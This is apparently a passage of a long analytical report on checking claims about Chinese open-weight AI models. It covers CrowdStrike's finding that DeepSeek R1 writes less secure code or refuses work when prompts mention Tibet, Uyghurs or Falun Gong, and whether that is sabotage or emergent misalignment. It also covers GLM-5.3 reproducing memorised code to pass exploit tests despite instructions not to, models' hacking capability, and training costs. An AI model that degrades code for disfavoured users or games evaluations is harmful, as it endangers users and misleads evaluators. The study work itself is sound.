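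R1 also refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases, while Western models almost always wrote it. CrowdStrike could read R1's reasoning, which often contained a complete plan for the program, followed by a one-line refusal. The team had run the model without filters, so the refusal must come from the weights.

In a follow-up, CrowdStrike asked R1 to build a website for a Uyghur community. The site had sign-up forms and an administrator's page but didn't check who was logged in, so anyone could open the administrator's page and see users' data. CrowdStrike repeated the request, without reporting how many times, and every version had severe flaws. A website for a football fan club also had flaws, but they were much milder.

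CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained R1 to write insecure code. It suggests that DeepSeek may have added training to comply with Chinese law, which requires AI services to "adhere to core socialist values". That training could have led R1 to associate words like "Uyghurs" with negative things in general, which could then have made its code less secure. Researchers call it emergent misalignment when training a model on something narrow changes its behaviour in areas the training didn't cover.

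The numbers also fit an accident better than deliberate sabotage. A saboteur would gain little from a trigger that spoils eight more programs in every hundred, especially when closely related words make the model refuse outright and so expose the sabotage. This isn't proof, because a small effect would also be easier to deny.

Others, including some at CrowdStrike, read the study less carefully. Adam Meyers, the company's head of counter-adversary operations, told Cyber Daily that the finding was "a supply-chain risk" and not merely bias. VentureBeat's *DeepSeek injects 50% more security bugs* described DeepSeek as "weaponizing" Chinese regulation. Uren (2025) reports in *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line* that Republican congressman Darin LaHood cited the study as evidence that the Communist Party would use any tool to undermine American security.

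### How solid is the Tibet figure?

The "50%" in VentureBeat's headline overstates a relative increase of about 43%, from 19% to 27.2%. Each version of the introduction produced 50 × 5 = 250 programs, so 27.2% means 68 vulnerable programs, while the plain version would have produced about 48. The headline is based on that difference of about 20 programs.

A standard way to check whether a gap like this could be chance is to divide it by its expected random variation:

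z = (0.272 − 0.19) / √(0.272 × 0.728 / 250 + 0.19 × 0.81 / 250) ≈ 2.2

Chance alone produces a z of 2.2 or more about 1.4% of the time. That would be decent evidence if the team had tested only Tibetan control systems, but they compared 120 versions with the plain one. Even if none of the introductions made any difference, one or two would probably look this bad (120 × 1.4% is about 1.7). This calculation is crude and a little unfair to CrowdStrike, because using the same 50 tasks each time removes some of the random variation. CrowdStrike reports that several triggers had statistically significant effects, but doesn't say how it allowed for testing so many.

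Uren suspects CrowdStrike of cherry-picking because it gives the rate for a control system in Tibet but not for Taiwan, Hong Kong or other customers in Tibet. He assumes those rates were less dramatic. *China foes get worse results using DeepSeek, research suggests*, an earlier Tom's Hardware article that draws on a Washington Post report, supports him a little. It gives a rate of 22.8% for an industrial control system with no mention of Tibet. If the team scored both cases the same way, only 11 more programs out of 250 were vulnerable when Tibet was added, a difference that could easily be chance.

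The same account gives 42.1% for the Islamic State. That gap is much too large to be chance, even with 120 comparisons, so R1 probably does write worse code for some customers. But the Islamic State is not a particular enemy of Beijing. The result suggests that R1's code gets worse for groups with bad reputations in general, which fits well with CrowdStrike's explanation that the effect is accidental.

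The best defence of the study is that CrowdStrike gave the same prompts to other models, including two Western ones. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that the Western models didn't show the effect in the same way. If the judge were marking code down for mentioning Tibet, the Western models' code should have scored worse too. Uren gives a baseline of 16% for one Western model, so R1 was about as secure as that model on neutral prompts. CrowdStrike could have settled most of these doubts by publishing the rates for every trigger and every model.

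CrowdStrike also chose all of its triggers in advance, and it admits that political ones were easy to anticipate. The study therefore provides some evidence about Tibet as a trigger, but none about triggers that nobody at CrowdStrike thought of.

### Attempts to repeat it

A group in MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, couldn't reproduce CrowdStrike's result. In *Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code*, gersonkroiz reports that even telling R1 its employer was affiliated with a Falun Gong terrorist group didn't make its code more vulnerable. But about 85% of R1's code was vulnerable before the group added any trigger, which left little room for it to get worse. The group also lacked a background in security, and CrowdStrike hadn't published many of the details they needed. Their failure is a reason for caution about CrowdStrike's finding,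 but it doesn't refute it.

The choice of tasks probably explains much of the gap between 19% and 85% for the same model. A commenter read some of the programs and agreed that they were insecure, so the judge wasn't simply too strict. In *Hidden in the Comments* (2026), ten open-weight models wrote code with weaknesses of medium or higher severity only 2 to 5% of the time on ordinary prompts. In *Usability as a Weapon* (2026), DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote secure code on 37 of 75 tasks, fewer than GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 or Gemini 3 Flash. The percentage of insecure code in one study therefore means very little without another model's score on the same tasks.

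The closest thing to a follow-up on newer models is *What's in America's Code?* (2026) by Booz Allen, a consulting firm that does a lot of work for the US government. Booz Allen ran more than 2,800 trials on four Chinese models and Claude Opus 4.6, asking for the same software twice, once for no particular customer and once for a US government agency. Qwen3-Coder's vulnerability score was 130% higher for the government. Scores for DeepSeek V4 Pro and MiniMax M2.5 rose by 20% or less, Kimi K2.5's didn't change, and Claude's fell by 18%.

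This supports CrowdStrike's general idea that the customer's identity can affect the code, but with a different trigger and mostly in a different model. The effect barely appeared in R1's successor. Booz Allen's *There are major risks with allowing Chinese LLMs to code*, a web page with a recorded discussion, offers a possible mechanism. When told that the customer was a federal agency, some models wrote 70 to 150 lines of reasoning about what Chinese policy allowed, then produced worse code. One speaker compared the result to a castle wall with weak mortar but no secret gate. Booz Allen says it has no proof that anyone introduced the flaws on purpose.

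Booz Allen still wants the government to ban these models from federal work and critical infrastructure, and it concludes that a model's country of origin affects code quality. Its own results make that conclusion hard to defend. Help Net Security's *The security questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software* notes that Kimi K2.5 had the lowest vulnerability score of the five models, below Claude's. One expensive American model is also weak evidence for conclusions about a country. The article adds that Booz Allen sells AI evaluation services.

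The evidence that Chinese models refuse some coding tasks for political reasons has held up better, because two companies found such refusals using different prompts and models. In Booz Allen's tests, all four Chinese models refused some coding tasks on subjects that Beijing considers sensitive, from 8% of them for DeepSeek V4 Pro to 80% for MiniMax M2.5, compared with 2% for Claude. When Booz Allen replaced China with Russia in these prompts as a control, the models usually did the work. Several testers, including CAISI, also found R1 easy to jailbreak. Nobody outside CrowdStrike has reproduced its finding that R1 writes less secure code for Tibetans or Uyghurs.

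A company can run the comparison itself, using its own name and coding tasks. It needs many repeats because the same prompt can produce a refusal on one run and weak code on the next, as Booz Allen's *What's in America's Code Technical Appendix* explains. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 19% to 27%, the company would need about 410 programs with its name in the prompt and another 410 without.

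## Can outsiders check the developers' capability claims?

Developers publish much more about what their models can do than about how secure they are. When Z.ai released GLM-5.2, it published coding results but, as CAISI noted, none for hacking ability or safeguards. Capability claims are also easier to check than most, because anyone can download the weights and run the same test.

DeepSeek V4 Pro is the clearest case. DeepSeek's own results showed the model to be about as capable as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which had come out about two months earlier. CAISI found it closer in capability to GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

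CAISI and DeepSeek disagree about which tests to use, but neither seems to have reported false numbers. CAISI reran GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and reproduced DeepSeek's published score.

### Same model, different tests

CAISI ran nine benchmarks on V4 Pro. The table averages the three maths contests into one row.

| Benchmark | Task | V4 Pro | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
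| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Solve hard hacking challenges | 32% | 46% | 71% |
| PortBench | Rewrite a program in another programming language | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| ARC-AGI-2, semi-private set | Solve abstract reasoning puzzles | 46% | 63% | 79% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fix reported problems in real software | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| FrontierScience | Solve olympiad and research-level science problems | 74% | 72% | 79% |
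| GPQA-Diamond | Answer graduate-level science questions | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| Three maths contests | Solve advanced high-school problems | 96% | 94% | 98% |

On the six benchmarks in the last four rows, V4 Pro averages 88% and Opus 4.6 averages 87%. Those results alone would support DeepSeek's claim. On the first three benchmarks, V4 Pro averages 41%, Opus 4.6 56% and GPT-5.5 76%. DeepSeek's technical report included none of those three, and it couldn't have included PortBench, because CAISI built that benchmark and keeps it private.

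One possible explanation is contamination, where a benchmark's questions get into a model's training data and the model can then score well by remembering answers. Irregular, a company that tests AI models' hacking skills, found something close to this in Z.ai's newer model, GLM-5.3. Its researchers planted flaws in open-source programs and asked the model to find them. According to *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026), code the model had rebuilt from memory contributed to roughly 80% of the successful runs the researchers examined. In some runs the code gave the model an early clue, and in others it supported a finding the model had already made. In separate tests, GLM-5.3 repeatedly reproduced remembered code after the researchers told it not to. Irregular had seen closed models rely on memory too, so American models' scores on public tests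 may have the same problem.

Held-out benchmarks, whose questions are unpublished, avoid most of this. PortBench is one. CAISI also counts the ARC-AGI-2 set as held out, although it is "semi-private", so a few outside parties may have seen the puzzles. CAISI ran V4 Pro on servers it controlled, so DeepSeek never received the questions. CAISI tests OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through online services, so those questions leave its control. There is no evidence that anyone trained on them, but any leak would help the American models in the comparison.

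V4 Pro's low scores on the held-out tests don't prove that DeepSeek trained on published questions. V4 Pro also did badly on CTF-Archive-Diamond, which is public. OpenAI's small model GPT-5.4 mini shows the same drop as V4 Pro, from 73% on SWE-Bench Verified to 41% on PortBench. Both companies' training data may have contained SWE-Bench problems, or PortBench may be harder for weaker models.

Selective reporting is a simpler explanation. DeepSeek chose which benchmarks to report, while CAISI committed to its list in advance and so could not drop benchmarks with inconvenient results. Suppose a developer runs ten tests, each with a random error of about five points, and publishes the best five. Its average will be nearly four points too high, even though it reported every score accurately. CAISI did not publish its list beforehand, so outsiders have to take its word for the timing. By July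 2026, when it tested GLM-5.2, CAISI had dropped ARC-AGI-2 from the list and added ExploitBench.

### Turning nine scores into one

CAISI combines the benchmarks with a method from exam research called item response theory. It treats each AI model as a student and each task as an exam question. A model with ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability

p = σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

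If ability (θ) equals difficulty (δ), p is one half. CAISI collected the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks, including some older ones, and looked for the values of θ and δ that best fit the results.

The formula becomes simpler in terms of odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure:

p / (1 − p) = e^(θ − δ)

Dividing one model's odds by another's on the same task cancels δ, so the better model's odds are higher by the same factor on every task. CAISI then rescales θ so that 400 points mean a tenfold difference in odds. GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and V4 Pro 800, a gap of 460 points:

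10^(460 / 400) ≈ 14

If V4 Pro solves a task half the time, its odds are 1 to 1. GPT-5.5's odds are then about 14 to 1, or a 93% chance of solving it. If V4 Pro solves a task 10% of the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 61% of the time. If V4 Pro solves a task 97% of the time, GPT-5.5 can only get to 99.8%. The maths contests therefore barely separate the two, because every strong model has nearly mastered them.

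CAISI's 95% intervals are 28 points either way for both models. If the errors are independent, the factor is between 11 and 18. That range reflects only statistical uncertainty, not uncertainty from the choice of benchmarks.

The method also assumes that one number can describe a model, and V4 Pro's results don't fit that assumption well. V4 Pro matches GPT-5.5 on one of the maths contests, at 96%, but solves less than half as many hacking challenges. Its score of 800 falls between its stronger maths results and its weaker hacking results.

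### GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3

Z.ai made a claim similar to DeepSeek's. It called GLM-5.2 the strongest open-source model on standard coding benchmarks and placed it between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. That placement would make it at most two months behind when it came out in June 2026.

CAISI agreed with the first part of the claim, judging GLM-5.2 probably the strongest open-weight model for coding, but its tests did not support the second part. GLM-5.2 scored 42% on PortBench, against 61% for Opus 4.8, and did no better than V4 Pro. Even on the public SWE-Bench Verified, it scored 75% to Opus 4.8's 87%. Overall, CAISI found it similar to GPT-5.2, which was six months old.

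CAISI rated GLM-5.2 level with Opus 4.6 on hacking, a gap of only four months. Z.ai made no claim about hacking, so in this one area the outside test was more favorable than the publisher's account.

Moonshot's Kimi K3, launched a month later, did better than GLM-5.2 but was far behind the leading American models. UK AISI and CAISI tested it on all 41 tasks in ExploitBench, which awards points for each stage of an attack. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 24%, while the leading American models averaged 76.2% (Shen, 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). Kimi K3 never reached the last stage, in which the attacker can run any code on the target, while the best American models reached it on 20 tasks.

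The testers also had Kimi K3 attack a simulated company network called The Last Ones. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average, Kimi K3 got to step 17, GLM-5.2 to step 11 and the best American models to step 28.5. Kimi K3 finished the attack in one of its ten attempts. That is already worrying for a company with poor defences, though nobody was defending the simulated network.

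These results show that Kimi K3 is behind, but not precisely how far. One success in ten is consistent with a true success rate from under 1% to about 45%. The institutes give Kimi K3's overall hacking score a wider interval than other models' because that score is based only on ExploitBench.

The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests a reason Kimi K3 is so much worse at hacking than at other tasks. A US official has accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's model Fable. Anthropic blocks advanced hacking requests, so a model trained on Fable's outputs would have seen few examples of hacking. The scores fit this explanation, but they would also fit if Moonshot hadn't trained Kimi K3 much on hacking.

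### Did a Chinese model match Mythos Preview?

In September 2026, Anthropic published *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026), which compares Z.ai's (formerly Zhipu's) GLM-5.3 to Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview five months earlier and shared it only with selected defenders because it was so good at building attacks. The paper found that GLM-5.3 could also build complete exploits on its own. In a joint report with another committee, the House Committee on Homeland Security cited this as a sign that Chinese models are no longer "safely six months behind" in areas such as cybersecurity.

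Anthropic sells closed models, so it benefits when people worry about open ones. On the other hand, it gains nothing commercially by admitting that a free model is nearly as good as one it had held back. Other evidence supports the finding:

- Z.ai reported 54.4% on ExploitBench for GLM-5.3, according to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3, Edging Past Western Rivals* (2026). In July, CAISI had measured Mythos Preview at 57.2%.
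- Japan's AI Safety Institute found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good at developing exploits as its predecessor, as the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026) reports.
- The research organisation Epoch AI had GLM-5.3 build working exploits for six versions of the Firefox browser, starting from security patches that hadn't yet reached users. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put the cost at about $1,000 each.

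The ExploitBench comparison is rough, because Z.ai and CAISI may have run the test differently. CAISI's own figure for GLM-5.2 was 21% in early July and 24% in the Kimi K3 report two weeks later, and neither report explains the change. The Firefox test is harder to dismiss, because a model can't have memorised an attack that nobody had published.

GLM-5.3 comes close to Mythos Preview at building exploits. "Nears", the word in the headline of Abdullahi (2026), *Anthropic Finds GLM-5.3 Nears Mythos Preview in Exploit Tests*, describes the evidence better than "matches". GLM-5.3 reached that level about four months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, but the leading American models had improved further by then. Barry (2026), *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, reports that on Epoch AI's wider index of hacking ability, GLM-5.3 scores where closed models did six to seven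 months earlier. The committees were right about exploits, but the six-month assumption still holds fairly well for hacking in general. These results don't settle whether a six-month gap is safe.

Z.ai's most eye-catching claim, that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym against 83.8% for Anthropic's Mythos 5, was weaker evidence. CyberGym tests whether models can find known vulnerabilities, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), and a model might have read about those in training. GLM-5.3 did worse than Western models on other security and coding benchmarks, according to SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026).

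### The dispute over eight months

Brand and Lambert (2026) criticize CAISI's estimate for V4 Pro in *Latest open artifacts (#21)*, a newsletter about open models. They argue that three benchmarks explain the large gap in scores and that each has a problem. CAISI ran V4 Pro on only a subset of the CTF-Archive-Diamond tasks and used its scoring model to fill in the remaining results. Outsiders cannot inspect PortBench. CAISI scored ARC-AGI-2 differently from the public leaderboard.

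The weighting strengthens this objection. CAISI weighted its five subject areas equally, so the single current benchmarks in hacking and abstract reasoning each count for a fifth of V4 Pro's result. PortBench, one of two software benchmarks, counts for a tenth. The three tests on which V4 Pro did badly therefore make up half the total. But if CAISI had weighted all nine benchmarks equally, a third of the result would have come from maths contests that barely distinguish strong models.

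British results partly address the complaint about hacking. In UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), V4 Pro did about as well on 70 short hacking tasks as Opus 4.5, which was five months older. On The Last Ones, which requires long plans, it did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and wasn't the best model at hacking even when it was released. A lag of eight months therefore looks too pessimistic for short tasks but reasonable for long ones.

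Brand and Lambert also object to the harness, the software that connects a model to its tools. CAISI gave every model the same simple loop and token budget. Developers train their models to work in richer harnesses, such as Anthropic's Claude Code, so the simple loop may not show all that the models can do. Brand and Lambert mention that the programming tool Bun has moved from one language to another, with a million lines changed, while benchmarks like CAISI's suggest such work is still out of reach for models.

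Using a common harness is defensible, because otherwise a tester can't tell whether the model or the software around it produced the result, but it may handicap some models more than others. KrASIA reports that GLM-5.3 ranks second on the coding benchmark FrontierSWE, behind only Claude Fable 5, when it runs inside Claude Code. Prompts also affect scores. For GLM-5.2's maths tests, CAISI used a short prompt from Z.ai that only told the model how to lay out its answer, and found that scores were 5 to 10% lower without it. That is more than the difference between GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.8 on any of the three contests. UK AISI, which made no special effort to get the best out of each model, says its setup probably underestimates open models slightly.

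The complaint about secrecy is harder to resolve, because developers can train on any test that is public. CAISI has promised to publish a detailed description of PortBench, which would help, but having several testers with separate private benchmarks would help more. Stanford's 2026 AI Index found a much smaller gap than CAISI did, but it used public leaderboards, and developers can see what those reward. Brand and Lambert also disagree about how far open models trail the best closed ones, and Brand thinks the gap is smaller.

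### What other trackers find

Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a general index of capability. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) puts the average gap from January to May 2026 at four months, slightly more than the three months Epoch found in October 2025. The uncertainty is large. Epoch AI (2026) scores Kimi K2.6 at 151.6, with an interval from 148.4 to 159.3 that includes the scores of both GPT-5 (150.0) and GPT-5.5 (158.2), which came out eight months apart. Some of the error is probably common to all the models, so the ranking is likely more reliable than the intervals suggest.

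The testing company Artificial Analysis runs another index. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used it to find when a public closed model had first reached the score of each open-weight release. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind when its weights came out, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind. By 3 December, K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, only because 29 days had passed since its release. A model's lag is smallest on release day, and the comparison leaves out closed models that companies haven't released.

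| Model | Source of the estimate | Subject | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek | General | 2 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI | General | 8 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | UK AISI | Short hacking tasks | 5 months |
| GLM-5.2 | Z.ai | Coding | 2 months or less |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | General | 6 months |
| GLM-5.2 | UK AISI | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| GLM-5.3 | Barry | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
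| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Raschka | General | 2 months |

Outside estimates of the gap range from two to eight months, and CAISI's figure for V4 Pro is the highest. Part of the spread reflects real differences between models and changes in the gap over time. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026) that the gap moves in cycles, in which a closed lab makes a breakthrough and pulls ahead, then others work out how it was done and catch up, taking about half as long with each new generation. They also argue against using one set of benchmarks for every period, because each benchmark stops being informative once developers have mastered it.

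Developers' claims sometimes hold up under outside testing. Moonshot said that Kimi K3.1 Pro was among the best models in the world, and Artificial Analysis ranked it above OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra (Franzen, 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*). The benchmarks may also need checking. Epoch reviewed eight and found that one passed, three were flawed and four came with too little information to judge (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

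### Why a score is a lower bound

Testing works better for capability claims than for any other claim a publisher might make, because success is hard to fake. If a model rewrites a program and the new version passes tests the model has never seen, the model can do that task, whatever its publisher intended. The tester also knows what a right answer looks like, unlike someone searching for an unknown backdoor trigger. Other people can repeat the test on the same weights, although quantized copies may score differently.

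Failing a test proves much less than passing one, since a model may fail because the token budget ran out, the prompt was poor, the harness was unfamiliar or the model refused. So a score on a held-out test is a lower bound on what the model could do for somebody who tried harder. A score on published questions doesn't give a lower bound for new problems, because the model may have memorized the answers.

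Outside checks of capability claims matter little to a company choosing a model, because it can test the model on its own work with its own software. They matter much more to people estimating what an attacker could do. Moonshot says it deliberately limited Kimi K3.1 Pro's ability to carry out cyberattacks, according to China Daily's *Moonshot AI launches upgraded Kimi model* (2026). If it did so only through refusals, which are easy to remove, a low hacking score would be weak evidence about the danger. If it left hacking out of the training instead, an attacker would have to teach the model to hack, which takes more skill and money.

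## Can outsiders check what the models cost?

The publishers of Chinese open-weight models compete on price as well as capability. Outsiders can measure how much a finished model costs to run, but what the publisher spent on training is much harder to check. Training spending still matters for trust, because it is one of the few things publishers report about a training process that no outsider saw.

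### What a model costs to run

Providers charge by the token, so the cost of a job depends on the token price and the number of tokens the model uses. A model with cheap tokens can be expensive if it reasons at length before every answer. CAISI therefore ran models on its benchmarks and compared the cost of completing the same tasks with each one.

In September 2025, NIST reported that one American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek V3.1 for similar performance across 13 benchmarks. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) identifies the American model as GPT-5 mini. By May 2026, however, CAISI had found DeepSeek V4 Pro cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks. Across the seven, V4 Pro ranged from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive.

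Such results depend heavily on which American model is used for comparison. For V4 Pro, CAISI excluded American models that did significantly worse on public benchmarks or whose tokens cost significantly more, which left only GPT-5.4 mini. This is a tough comparison for V4 Pro because it rules out every expensive American model, but it suits a buyer who wants the cheapest model that can do the job. A buyer who already pays for GPT-5.5 would probably save more by switching to V4 Pro than this comparison suggests, but would get a weaker model.

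The choice of comparison model mattered even more when R1 came out in January 2025. Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1* (2025) compares it with OpenAI's o1, which had similar benchmark scores. R1 cost $2.20 per million output tokens and o1 cost $60, about 27 times as much. But Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) pointed out in *DeepSeek Debates*, from the chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis, that Google had released Gemini Flash 2.0 Thinking a month before R1 at a lower price. Google's model also beat R1 on the benchmarks Google reported, though there were only three.

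The cost comparison also depends on the kind of work, because providers charge different prices for new input, recently processed (cached) input and output. Cached input is much cheaper than new input. For V4 Pro, CAISI used prices per million tokens of $1.74 for new input, $0.0145 for cached input and $3.48 for output. For GPT-5.4 mini, it used $0.75, $0.075 and $4.50. The table applies these prices to three hypothetical jobs, assuming that both models use the same number of tokens.

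| Job | New input | Cached input | Output | V4 Pro | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarise a long document | 100,000 | 0 | 1,000 | $0.18 | $0.08 |
| Answer a hard question | 1,000 | 0 | 20,000 | $0.07 | $0.09 |
| Work as an agent for many turns | 50,000 | 1,000,000 | 20,000 | $0.17 | $0.20 |

V4 Pro costs more than twice as much for summarising documents but less for the other two jobs. A company can do this calculation with its own token counts and will learn more from it than from CAISI's averages.

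CAISI also compared costs only on tasks that both models solved. That is a sensible way to put the models on equal terms, but it leaves out failed attempts, which customers also pay for. V4 Pro and GPT-5.4 mini each solved only about a third of the hard hacking challenges, so the cost comparison excluded at least about two-thirds of them.

CAISI used the developers' list prices, even though it ran V4 Pro on servers it controlled. A bank that runs the weights itself to keep its data away from DeepSeek pays for chips and electricity instead, and its cost per token depends largely on how busy it keeps the chips. That cost may be higher than DeepSeek's price. Patel and colleagues thought in 2025 that DeepSeek was selling R1 at cost to gain customers, and Epoch AI also thought DeepSeek's profit margin was very small.

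### Where the $5.6 million comes from

The best-known training cost is DeepSeek's figure for V3, the model R1 is built on. DeepSeek multiplied the hours its chips (GPUs) worked by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. The V3 figures come from the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) and the R1 figures from a revised version of *DeepSeek-R1* (2025).

| Stage | GPU-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
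| V3: pre-training | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| V3: training on longer texts | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| V3: post-training | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| **V3 total** | **2,788,000** | **$5,576,000** |
| R1-Zero, an experimental reasoning model | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Creating training data for R1 | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| **R1 total** | **147,000** | **$294,000** |

DeepSeek stated in its V3 report that the $5.6 million cost covers only the official training run, not earlier research and experiments. Many people repeated the number without that qualification.

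The $294,000 figure for R1 became public in September 2025, when *Nature* published a peer-reviewed version of the R1 paper. It covers even less than the V3 figure, because R1 started from V3's pre-trained weights. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* notes that the $294,000 is in addition to roughly $6 million spent on the underlying model. The figure also excludes DeepSeek's trial runs on older chips with a smaller model of 30 billion weights, and the wages of the people who checked R1's training examples.

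### What outsiders can check

Epoch AI tested whether V3's pre-training cost was plausible by estimating how much arithmetic the training needed. V3 has 671 billion weights but uses only about 37 billion for any one token. Processing a token takes about two operations (additions or multiplications) per active weight, and working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more. DeepSeek reported training on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the total is

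6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations

DeepSeek used H800 chips, which can do about 1.5 × 10¹⁵ low-precision operations a second. In 2,664,000 hours they could have done

2,664,000 × 3,600 × 1.5 × 10¹⁵ ≈ 1.4 × 10²⁵ operations

The chips therefore ran at about 23% of their top speed. That is believable, since chips in a large cluster spend much of their time waiting for data from one another. Denain and Wu (2026) assume 15 to 35% for pre-training in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, a later Epoch AI analysis. At those speeds and $2 an hour, the same computation would have cost between $3.5 million and $8.1 million, a range that includes DeepSeek's $5.3 million for pre-training. Epoch AI found no evidence of underreporting and concluded that the cost was, if anything, high for such a model.

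Outsiders can confirm most of the inputs to this calculation. V3's size and structure are visible in the files that DeepSeek released, and the chip's speed is public. But the number of training tokens comes only from DeepSeek. Epoch AI thought 14.8 trillion was reasonable because other models of that size used similar amounts. If DeepSeek had used twice as many, the result would have doubled too, and the weights don't record how many tokens were used.

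The calculation also can't show how many times DeepSeek trained the model before producing the version it released. DeepSeek reports that it never had to return to an earlier saved copy during the run. That may well be true, but only the company's training records could confirm it.

R1 was harder to check. In early 2025, before DeepSeek had published a cost, Epoch AI estimated about $1 million, more than three times what DeepSeek later reported. Epoch had to guess how many answers the model wrote at each training step, which it called its biggest source of uncertainty, and it assumed 65,536. With that many, R1-Zero alone would have needed about 6.1 × 10²³ operations, more than DeepSeek's reported 101,000 GPU-hours could deliver even at the chips' full speed. So either Epoch's guess was too high or DeepSeek's figure is too low. The guess seems more likely to be wrong, since DeepSeek describes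 using 512 answers per step in a related experiment on a smaller model.

DeepSeek's R1 figures are consistent with each other, though false figures could be too. DeepSeek reports running 512 chips for 198 hours on R1-Zero and about 80 hours on R1, which works out to the 101,000 and 41,000 GPU-hours in the table.

### What the figure leaves out

Patel and colleagues wrote that giving the $6 million as V3's cost was like giving the price of one part as the price of the whole product. They estimated that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 Nvidia chips of the H100 generation, including the slower versions made for China. They also estimated that its servers cost about $1.6 billion in total, plus $944 million to operate, and were confident that DeepSeek had spent well over $500 million on hardware.

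These estimates are much harder to check than the $5.6 million figure. SemiAnalysis sells detailed data on the chip industry, and the free part of its article gives the totals without showing how it calculated them. The estimates also cover far more than V3. DeepSeek shares the chips with High-Flyer, the hedge fund that created it, which uses some of them for trading. The 2,048 chips that trained V3 were about 4% of the estimated total. DeepSeek could therefore have spent $5.6 million on the final run and also have more than $1 billion worth of servers.

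Better evidence on research costs comes from two other Chinese companies. MiniMax and Z.ai listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026 and had to disclose what they spent on computing for research and development. Denain and Wu estimated how much of that spending went into the final training of each company's released models. OpenAI's figures are for 2024.

| Company | Computing for research and development | Share spent on final training runs |
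|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | $216 million | 12.3% |

Z.ai's share is about $27 million for all the models it released in the year to September 2025. The estimates have wide error bars because Denain and Wu had to assume chip prices and speeds and, for some models, how much computing the training took. If DeepSeek's share was between OpenAI's and MiniMax's, a final run costing $5.6 million would imply about $25 million to $58 million of computing for research and development. This is only a rough guide because outsiders don't know DeepSeek's share.

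Staff and data are additional costs. DeepSeek has said that it obtains some datasets from outside suppliers under signed agreements, according to Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, but its published training costs cover only GPU-hours.

Outsiders know more about what the 2026 models cost to run than about what they cost to train. CAISI's evaluation of V4 Pro does not estimate its training cost, and CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 covers neither kind of cost. The main public claims about training costs now come from the American government, which argues that Chinese publishers saved money by copying American models.

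### The distillation advisory

Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused foreign companies in April 2026 of using distillation to release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost. In September, the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI went further in a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), which names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai.

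The agencies allege that these companies extracted billions of tokens from American models in millions of exchanges, which significantly shortened development and reduced the cost of training. They also allege that the companies hid the traffic, for example by using resellers that strip out user information, and saved money by buying premium subscriptions in bulk and sharing them among teams of developers. The advisory lists American models that the companies targeted. The agencies call DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure "misleading" because it leaves out the true cost of data obtained by distillation.

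The advisory is specific about methods but contains no logs, sample exchanges or estimates of how much anybody saved. The agencies may have such evidence but not want to reveal how they got it. Outsiders still have to trust the agencies' account, just as they have to trust DeepSeek's figure for the number of training tokens.

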